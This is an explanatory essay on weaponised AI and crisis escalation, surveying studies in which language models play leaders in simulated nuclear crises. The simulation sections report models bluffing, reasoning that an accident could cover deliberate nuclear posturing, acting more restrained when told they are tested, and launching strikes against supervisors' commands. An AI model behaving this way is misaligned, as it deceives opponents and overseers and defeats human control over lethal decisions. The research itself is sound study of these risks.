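# Controls on weaponised AI: how far norms, arms control and regulation reduce the risk of escalation

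## How can weaponised AI make a crisis escalate?

Weaponised AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use in weapons, to choose targets, or to advise commanders and leaders on the use of force. Governments, companies and international bodies have responded to its spread with several kinds of control. Norms are shared expectations about proper conduct and have no legal force of their own. Arms control goes further, in that states agree to limit weapons or their use and usually want verification, a way to check that the others keep the agreement. States also write their own rules for developing, testing and approving military technology, and market regulation governs who may make, sell, buy or export AI and its components. Much of the debate about these controls concerns civilians and the laws of war. It is a separate question whether the controls make a confrontation between states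 less likely to become a war, or a small war less likely to become a large one, and the answer depends on how AI could cause such escalation.

### What the term covers

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone that loiters until it detects a radar and then flies into it, entered service in the late 1980s. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes weapons of that generation as predictable because their tracking functions are simple. Russia's Lancet, widely used in Ukraine, reportedly relies on AI to find its targets, and software that has learned from examples is much harder to predict.

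An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information or proposes targets and courses of action to a person who decides. The US programme Project Maven, already in service, is one example. These systems do not fire weapons, but they count as weaponised AI because they can lead a commander to approve a strike largely on the strength of the software's proposal. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran.

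AI is also entering missile warning, on which decisions about nuclear weapons depend. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that in September 2026 the Pentagon asked firms for a tool that fuses satellite, radar and intelligence data into threat alerts within five seconds, and preferably two. The alerts could go to an analyst or directly into automated processes. However, Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

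### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the US research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, uses an episode from NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia to show how subjective the thresholds for escalation are. Planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation of the war. Sometimes a state does not know its own threshold until another party crosses it.

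RAND sorts escalation by how it comes about. Deliberate escalation is chosen to gain an advantage or avoid a defeat, as when Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, hoping to strangle the British economy. Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act affects the other side in a way nobody foresaw. In 1950, United Nations forces drove into North Korea after their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, and China did. Accidental escalation starts with an error or malfunction. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force chose to raid Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

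The familiar image of an escalation ladder fits only deliberate escalation because, as RAND notes, "you cannot fall up a ladder". RAND prefers the image of a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom.

The distinction matters in practice because a threat can deter deliberate escalation but not an act whose author does not realise that it is escalatory. Preventing such acts calls for clarity about where the thresholds lie, while preventing accidents calls for reliable equipment, training and firm rules on when forces may shoot. These remedies can also conflict. Measures to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, and a state that works hard to reassure its opponent may convince it that it can safely act more aggressively.

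Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. The theory goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that fear of a surprise attack can be a reason to attack. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) defends a narrow version for nuclear weapons, in which political disputes bring states close to war and the fear of striking second may then lead them to attack. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, lists a threat to second-strike forces among the dangers. These are the weapons with which a state could still retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If AI improves intelligence and targeting enough to put those forces at risk, their owner has a reason to use them early.

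### The routes from machine to escalation

Almost every account of how weaponised AI could escalate a crisis mentions speed. If one navy lets software decide when its ships return fire, while officers in a rival navy still have to call headquarters, the rival will lose any exchange that ends before the call does. It can accept that disadvantage or hand the same decision to its own software. If both navies use software, their machines can trade several rounds before anyone in either capital knows that shooting has begun. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the extreme case, in which combat moves too fast for humans to control at all. Competition could push both sides to that point even if neither wants it.

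AI can speed up the advice leaders receive as well as the firing of weapons. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, fears that leaders of nuclear-armed states will feel compelled to authorise responses before they fully understand the situation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a weaker state that is losing ground might be tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Autonomous vehicles could also keep fighting after a ceasefire, because one that has lost its radio link cannot receive the news. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after a peace treaty had been signed because word travelled slowly.

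The danger from fast machines grows with how much a state expects to lose by waiting. Schelling (1960) pointed out in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a state that gains nothing by striking an hour sooner can wait for better evidence, and that an enemy who knows this can be calmer too.

Weaponised AI can also escalate a crisis through errors that nobody can explain in time. Machine-learning systems often fail abruptly when conditions differ from their training data, and rare events provide hardly any data. For example, there are no records of a nuclear missile attack from which a warning system could learn. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. CNAS adds that states may cut testing short to field a system before a rival does,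 and that this pressure is highest just before and during wars.

An officer who fires by mistake in a panic can explain what happened, and the government can apologise and punish the officer. An AI model's mistake may leave a government unable to do this. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, separates errors in an AI model that engineers can identify from errors that they cannot. After an error of the second kind, the government cannot explain what went wrong and has no good reason to promise that it will not happen again. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Meserole's judgement that calming the crisis would be exceedingly difficult if the victim had already taken the accident for aggression. Human review is the usual safeguard, but it weakens if reviewers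 fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Current language models can interpret an instruction such as to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. In 2021, CNAS wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand such an instruction. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports critical gaps in the reliability of the best models under adversarial testing, and in a crisis somebody may well try to fool them.

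The other side may also misread what a machine does. If an autonomous boat opens fire, its victims have to guess whether a government intended it as a signal or the software malfunctioned. CNAS concedes that the same doubt exists about human crews, who do not always follow their leaders' wishes. But when a crew opens fire, at least one person intended to shoot. With a machine, a state may mistake a malfunction for an attack or dismiss a real warning as a malfunction.

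AI can cause inadvertent escalation without malfunctioning, because the choice of target can mislead the other side. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025), gives the example of a state that uses AI in a cyberattack on such a system, intending only to fight a conventional battle. The owner might respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

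Last, leaders may be more willing to use force when no soldiers are at risk. CNAS suggests that they could accept more danger if they believe that fewer lives are at stake or that AI makes their weapons more precise. RAND's account of past conflicts lends this some support. Where the United States had little at stake, its aversion to casualties held it back, and weaker opponents exploited that. Removing the crews would presumably remove some of this restraint. Better engineering would not prevent the resulting escalation, because it would be deliberate and the equipment would be working as intended. CNAS also allows that leaders might instead come to see AI systems as uniquely dangerous and hesitate more.

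### The case that AI could calm a crisis

AI could also make escalation less likely by giving governments better information. Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. Agahi notes that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and could spot the odd readings of a failing sensor. An officer who learns within a minute that a warning is false gains time. Faster analysis can therefore offset the danger of faster action, but much depends on whether governments use the time saved to think or to strike sooner. CNAS adds that better intelligence could let rivals judge each other's strength accurately, and so foresee how a war would end without fighting it.

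*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concedes that delegation to AI might make decisions more rational. A footnote gives the contrary view that AI built to assume that opponents are rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

Losing machines instead of people may also help limit escalation. Leaders can more easily ignore a sunken drone boat, or sink one in return, than ignore dead sailors. Even deaths often don't lead to war. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, notes that the United States did not retaliate after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in 1962, and that the United States and Iran did not go to war after an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three US soldiers in January 2024. On this reading of history, inadvertent wars are rare.

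The cases that Lin-Greenberg cites are the best evidence against the alarming scenarios, but people in those cases had time to choose restraint, which they may not have if the argument about speed is right. Losing a machine matters little, which makes it easier to send one and also easier to forgive its loss, so argument alone seems unable to settle whether this makes escalation more or less likely.

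### A patrol-boat example

In a hypothetical example of accidental escalation, two states dispute a stretch of sea, and one sends armed patrol boats whose software classifies 10,000 contacts a day, most of them fishing boats and ferries. The software wrongly labels one contact in 10,000 as hostile, or one a day. Human reviewers catch 90% of these errors. In the remaining cases the boats attack, and the other side answers 5% of these attacks with force.

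escalations per day = contacts × error rate × share missed × chance of a forceful answer

With these figures, the expected number of escalations per day is 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in 200 days. If reviewers catch only 50% of the errors, it rises to 0.025, or one in 40 days, even though the software is still right 99.99% of the time. Over a 30-day standoff, the chance of at least one escalation is about 14% in the first case and about 53% in the second.

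Controls can act on different factors. An agreement to keep the boats out of the most contested waters reduces contacts. Testing reduces the error rate, better review reduces the share of errors missed, and a hotline might lower the chance of a forceful response. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected number of escalations. The same improvement in review removes a larger share of escalations where review is already good. Raising the share of errors caught from 90% to 95% halves the number of escalations, whereas raising it from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them.

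The last factor is how leaders decide to respond, which is easy to neglect because engineers can't control it. Schelling wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war". In August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against a North Vietnamese attack that, as RAND notes, never took place. The false contacts led to air strikes only because leaders in Washington decided to order them.

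The formula treats errors as independent, but real errors cluster. A change in the weather or a new type of fishing boat could produce a hundred errors in an afternoon, and the other side would hardly see them as a hundred separate mistakes. The factors in the formula also change together. In a tense week, the software has to handle unfamiliar behaviour, reviewers hurry, and the other side is more willing to shoot. If the error rate rises fivefold, reviewers catch half, and the chance of a forceful answer doubles to 10%, the boats cause an escalation every four days. If the other side's boats also run on software, the two systems may react to each other in ways that neither navy has tested. CNAS points to financial markets, where even fairly simple algorithms have interacted unpredictably.

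The formula covers only accidents. It leaves out a government ordering its boats to open fire, and an accurate attack that crosses a threshold nobody knew about. The real numbers to put into it are also unknown. Sisson writes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis, and Sun Chenghao, replying from the Chinese side, says it can't be calculated because there is too little data on real failures. The formula helps show where a control acts, but it can't be used as a forecast.

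### Four questions to ask of a control

A control's effect depends on which route to escalation it acts on. A rule that a person must approve every shot affects speed and errors. It does little about force that seems low-risk, since the person approving the shot may be the one who sees it that way. A control that helps with accidents may also do harm elsewhere, for the reasons RAND gives.

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) observes that once a crisis has started, not losing becomes a goal in itself. Governments may then abandon rules they kept in calmer years. CNAS finds that in past attempts to regulate new weapons, restraint frequently collapsed in war even where both sides had wanted it. But in the Second World War most of the belligerents spared some types of target and left certain weapons unused, so whether restraint will hold has to be judged case by case.

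A control on weaponised AI can reassure an adversary only if the adversary can see it, though an invisible one can still prevent an error. The calm Schelling describes depends on each side knowing that the other is able to wait. This is hard to know with AI because a drone that runs AI software can look just like one that does not. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who also replied to Sisson, says it is extremely difficult to tell such platforms apart from outside, and adds that the openness needed to prove compliance might expose military secrets.

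Most of what has been written about the four routes to escalation is argument, which is the easiest kind of evidence to produce. Field records show what forces did under real pressure, but for military AI the record is short and much of it is secret. Experiments allow clean comparisons, but the stakes in a simulation aren't real. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for example, uses language models to make the choices in simulated nuclear crises. Historical analogies, mostly from the Cold War, draw on real crises but involve different machines.

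## Do AI models escalate in simulated crises?

Armed forces want software that suggests what to do next as well as software that finds targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American programmes that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to suggest actions. The Pentagon wants one of them, Thunderforge, to draft operations plans and simulate courses of action for its commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Researchers can't test such software in a real nuclear crisis, so they put language models into simulated ones and record the models' choices.

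*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each run, one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days, and each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at the start, and none de-escalated over the course of a run. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they prefer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that nuclear strikes were rare.

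In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected their answers. Developers have since replaced all these models several times.

### A nuclear tournament

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one having far more nuclear warheads and the other a much larger army.

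On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

Separating the signal from the action made bluffing measurable. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had signalled in 72% and 75% of cases respectively, and Gemini did so in only half. Claude's signals were most reliable when little was at stake. Its actions matched them 84% of the time on the low rungs of the escalation ladder, but in the range that includes the first nuclear strikes, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see a record of these mismatches but did not adjust.

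The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action on the nuclear rungs, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. The player knew this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Players could explain an accident in their public statements, but some saw an advantage in the confusion. Claude reasoned that an unexplained accident could give cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness it had gained from an accident.

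Every game included nuclear signalling, and Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of them. That figure may be too high because it seems to count every choice at or above a limited nuclear strike on the escalation ladder, including threats to destroy cities, which use no weapon. Across 268 nuclear-level actions, the opponent responded by lowering its own level of escalation only a quarter of the time.

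Players reached all-out strategic nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule. In those two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a campaign of tactical strikes, and the program raised both to all-out war. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that there were only nine steps between the rung where accidents began and the top. A single accident could cover a third of that distance. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, by the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been warned that the enemy was about to strike first.

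Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else did. Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the players knew that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in open-ended games, but threatened strategic strikes when there was a deadline. When it played against itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went past the first rung of nuclear signalling. Claude did worse with deadlines, winning all six of its open-ended games but losing four of six with a deadline.

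Payne suspects that safety training raises the threshold for extreme action without ruling it out, so the prospect of certain defeat can still lead a model to take it. The results fit this explanation, but the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the prompt warned that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

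Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their starting positions, in about 7% of choices. Payne calls the result "somewhat alarming". The rules account for much of it. Each turn, the side whose action ranked higher on the ladder gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game, so conceding brought defeat closer. Several prompts also stated that a player who backed down would lose its allies or invite new challengers. No outcome rewarded both sides for settling. People might never have conceded under these rules either, but the tournament had no human players for comparison. It does show that safety training did not stop three commercial models from fighting a simulated nuclear war to win.

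### The same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked a simpler question far more often. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied which real state was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between not escalating, conventional force (threatened or used) and nuclear force (threatened or used).

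The models picked a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of escalation answers, with ERNIE the lowest and GLM the highest, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. The rarity of use looks consistent with the taboo that governments have observed since 1945, but Jensen and colleagues fear that advisers who suggest nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats seem normal.

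The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would get a confident recommendation without being warned that a second attempt might contradict it. Repeating the question and showing the commander the spread of answers would be a simple safeguard, but agreement between runs doesn't prove good judgement. Gemini gave the most consistent answers of the eight models and also chose nuclear use most often.

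Which state the model advised mattered more than how the team described the danger. Across all models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when North Korea was the deciding state and 10% when the United States was. The gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias, since some states threaten early use. Telling a model that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the share by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

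The team comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI. Scale AI is one of the contractors on the Thunderforge project, so it sells the kind of product being tested. The team has published its prompts and responses, so others can check the work.

### The evidence for restraint

Several experiments found much less escalation. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025), which predates the tournament, tested whether models take more risk when they are losing, as people tend to do. Five models faced a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a blocked trade route, each described in one version as a chance to gain and in another as a threat of loss. They could negotiate for a small, certain gain, match the other side's move for an even chance of twice as much, or escalate for a one-in-four chance of four times as much. The three options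 had the same expected value.

The models chose to escalate once in over 700 decisions in simulated crises. When a story about a sports final presented the same odds, models whose team was behind took the riskiest option 86% of the time. Payne thought this difference suggested that the language of diplomacy leads models to act like responsible statesmen, and that the warnings from Rivera's experiment were too simple.

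The models' restraint had limits. In the maritime crisis, they matched the opponent in 75% of decisions under threat of loss, against 45% when there was something to gain. When they read the border dispute in French, they escalated in 12 of 245 decisions. Because escalating never gave a better average result than negotiating, the study does not show what the models would have done if escalation had offered a real advantage.

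An experiment described in War on the Rocks, an American national-security magazine, gave two nuclear-armed states a long-standing border dispute and let the players set their own agendas. The designers expected escalation because of Rivera's and Payne's results. The states staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war and staged no demonstrations. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations with intermediate results. Nuclear weapons sometimes appeared, but their use was usually limited, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining amid severe damage.

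Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with American business students who had taken the same four classroom exercises. Three were about rivalry between states, over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and the fourth was about a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. They explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, but those choices became more severe from the first round to the second, so the explanations were a poor guide to their actions. The students' choices also became more severe, which suggests that rising tension in simulations, including Rivera's, may come from the way the exercise unfolds as much as from the models.

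### Why the experiments disagree

GPT-5.2's behaviour in these experiments depended heavily on the set-up. It used nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers in the benchmark, and in the tournament it accepted repeated defeats until it faced a deadline. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, cast it as adviser to a nuclear-armed state whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93% to 100% of runs, even where its side was already certain to win.

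The payoffs explain much of this. In Touchent's game, a launch guaranteed victory and the victim could not retaliate. The prompt never mentioned civilians and said that the leadership expected to win. Launching was the best move. In the tournament, escalating won territory at some risk, and in Payne's study of risk it brought no advantage. Together, the three studies suggest that models respond strongly to whatever the rules reward, so the experimenter's choice of rules partly determines the result.

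The choice of options affects the results too. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, and the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. They mostly used it to propose combining options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Of the 40 alternatives they proposed across all subjects, only one had a nuclear element. Refusing to play is the most restrained answer, but such experiments tend to exclude it. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused the direct question, and Payne left one Gemini model out of the study of risk because it often declined to decide in the military scenarios. Both choices are reasonable if the aim is to collect decisions, but they probably make the models look more warlike than an ordinary user would find them.

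A model answering for a real state can draw on that state's history, including pledges that an invented state would not have made. In a sample of answers that the benchmark team read closely, a quarter of those written for China invoked its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

Much of the gap between single questions and long games arises because a long game gives models more chances to choose nuclear use. Tournament games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both sides decided on every turn, so an average game had about 32 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear use in 32 decisions would be about 48%.

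chance of at least one nuclear use = 1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

A rate that looks negligible in a benchmark would thus produce nuclear use in nearly half of all games. This is below the 95% that Payne reports, and the estimate assumes that decisions are independent. In a game, each side responds to the other's last move, which can raise the rate as play goes on. Drinkall found such a drift in 90 simulated conflicts with three models, which accepted an average of 16.5 simulated civilian casualties per strike in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones.

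Changes in wording that should make no difference, such as the language of the prompt, can also change the outcome. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's runs with an English prompt and never with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to reason only in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese vocabulary carries the memory of the atomic bombings, which is plausible but hard to test without access to the training data. Language hardly affected five of the nine models, which launched in most runs regardless.

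Models answer differently when told they are being tested, which complicates all this research. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 newer models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to order a war. The forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost varied from question to question. In half the runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models.

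The sentence also changed which factors most influenced the models' choices. The probability of success counted most for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties counted most for 12 with it, mainly because the prospects of success and public support lost influence. In an earlier experiment on older models, *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) found that those two factors weighed about twice as heavily as any of the costs. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. But if a model can recognise a test without being told, it may show more restraint in tests than it would in an operations room, where nobody mentions human values.

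### Can users turn escalation down?

If wording can make a model more likely to escalate, it should also be able to make it less likely to. Elbaum and Panter, who worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tested this on a version of Rivera's game. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and a neutral scenario that began without an invasion or cyberattack. The game scored each action from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each variant ten times.

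Lowering a model's temperature setting makes its choice of words less random. Reducing it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score per nation by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation to the instructions cut the score by only 8%. Telling the model to write private notes on how to balance its goals against unwanted reactions cut it by 28%, and telling it to write notes on ways to de-escalate cut it by 57%. Evidently, making the model plan to avoid escalation helped more than informing it about escalation.

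The baseline produced 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per game, or about six over the ten games. There were none with the de-escalation notes. That is encouraging, but events this rare can cluster, and one bad game might account for most of the six. Tension still rose over the 14 days in every variant, reaching about 6.5 on the last day with the best measures and 11.1 without them.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. They argue that a small model with little safety training was a hard test, and that larger models should be easier to manage. Their results show that a user with no technical skill can substantially change a model's behaviour for free, but it is much less certain that the improvement would hold in real use.

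Lowering the temperature makes a model more predictable without making it more peaceful. If its most likely response to a desperate situation is a strike, it will recommend a strike nearly every time. The neutral scenario could not reveal this because nobody in it was desperate. The tournament supports this point, since GPT-5.2 looked harmless until it was about to lose. Elbaum and Panter themselves mention an earlier study in which models differed widely in how far they escalated, even at a temperature of 0.

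Elbaum and Panter's game also gave all eight nations the same instruction to seek de-escalation. In a crisis, one side might give its software that instruction while the other did not. The tournament offers a rough idea of what could follow. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games, its opponents learned that they could escalate safely against it, and it lost all of those games. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether their nations achieved their goals, so they cannot say how much the nations sacrificed for lower escalation scores. A commander who suspected that the instruction was seriously hurting their side could delete it in seconds, and would be most tempted to do so when a crisis was going badly. An adversary would not see the instruction, so it could not be reassured by it.

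A de-escalation prompt works only if the model follows it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. On this evidence, a de-escalation prompt is worth having but is a poor reason to give a model more authority.

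### From the simulation to a real crisis

In most of these experiments, the model's choice takes effect without human approval. A government would more likely use a model to draft options for staff officers to sort and a leader to accept or reject. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear launches. The simulations cannot show how much a model's recommendation would influence a leader, so researchers need experiments with human participants to measure this.

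The results also don't measure how likely a war is, because there is no record of real nuclear crises ending in nuclear use to calibrate them against. Payne adds that people may be less restrained than their record suggests, since 80 years is a short time and the nuclear taboo may never have come under enough pressure to break. A frequency such as 95% of games applies only to one set of rules and prompts, and changing either would change it.

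The finding that models are inconsistent is more likely to carry over to real crises, because it does not depend on the scenario being realistic. If a model gives different answers to an identical question in a test, there is no obvious reason to expect it to become more consistent when the reports it receives change by the hour. The simulations can also refute sweeping claims, such as that a commercial model will never recommend nuclear use, which the tournament contradicts, or that models always escalate, when one simulation recorded a single escalation in 700 decisions.

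Military versions may behave differently because the military adds instructions, classified documents and further training. Jensen and colleagues therefore want independent tests of each system in the configuration officers will use. These tests soon become outdated because developers release new models so often. Successors to all three of the tournament's models were already among the 20 that Chupilkin tested a few months later, and newer ones have followed. Developers can also change models hosted on their own servers without telling users, so a model that passed a test may have changed by the time officers use it.

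## Do people escalate more when machines fight or advise?

Experiments with human subjects can test how people respond to an attack by a machine, what they do when an enemy destroys a machine, and whether they act on a machine's advice. Few have been run because they are slower and more expensive than simulations with language models, and some of the most realistic have very small samples.

### Losing a drone instead of a crew

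In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. This suggests that governments react more calmly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, but the two incidents may have differed in other ways. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) compared scenarios in which only the aircraft differed.

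He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at a US air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom died. Each team had 30 minutes to draft a response.

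All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the teams that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one Army officer concluded. Two of the teams that lost a crew also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Anger played some part, but most of the discussion was about deterring the next attack. The drone teams held back even though they worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected.

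If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that lost a crew were the only three to recommend strikes. The result is unlikely to be luck, but seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is. Even if teams struck back after 30% of drone losses, all four teams that lost a drone would hold back about a quarter of the time.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot survived.

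The main weakness of the wargames is that nobody played Katunia, the rival state. Each team responded to a single incident, so the games show how first responses might differ but not how the crisis would develop. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a rival keeps shooting down drones, especially in a state with a small drone fleet.

### Cheap losses and bolder leaders

Other evidence supports the opposite worry, that leaders will send machines where they would not risk people. Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which US presidents, national-security officials and the American public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. At an event described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg said the result may be more frequent but generally less intense confrontations.

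The other side may also become bolder. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected no retaliation, so restraint after each loss can lead to more losses.

These findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. The main wargames and the officer survey suggest that people show restraint after a loss, while the studies of willingness to deploy support the fear that leaders will use force more readily in the first place. The two effects could cancel out. Suppose an air force flies ten crewed missions a month near a rival's border, the rival shoots down 1% of them, and half of the losses lead to retaliatory strikes.

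retaliatory strikes per month = missions × share shot down × share of losses that lead to strikes

If an air force flies 10 missions with crews, the rival shoots down 1% of them, and half of the losses lead to strikes, the expected number of strikes is 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05. With drones, the air force flies 40 missions, the rival shoots down 5% of them, and only 2.5% of the losses lead to strikes, so the expected number is 40 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.05. The totals match because there are 20 times as many drone losses, each 20 times less likely to lead to a strike. Nobody has measured all three factors in one experiment, so it is unclear which effect is stronger in practice.

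### Machines that act on their own

People flew the drones in these studies by remote control, and autonomous weapons may provoke a different reaction. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) used survey experiments to study AI in crises. According to a Cato Institute summary, US national-security practitioners made significantly different decisions when their own forces or a rival's used AI.

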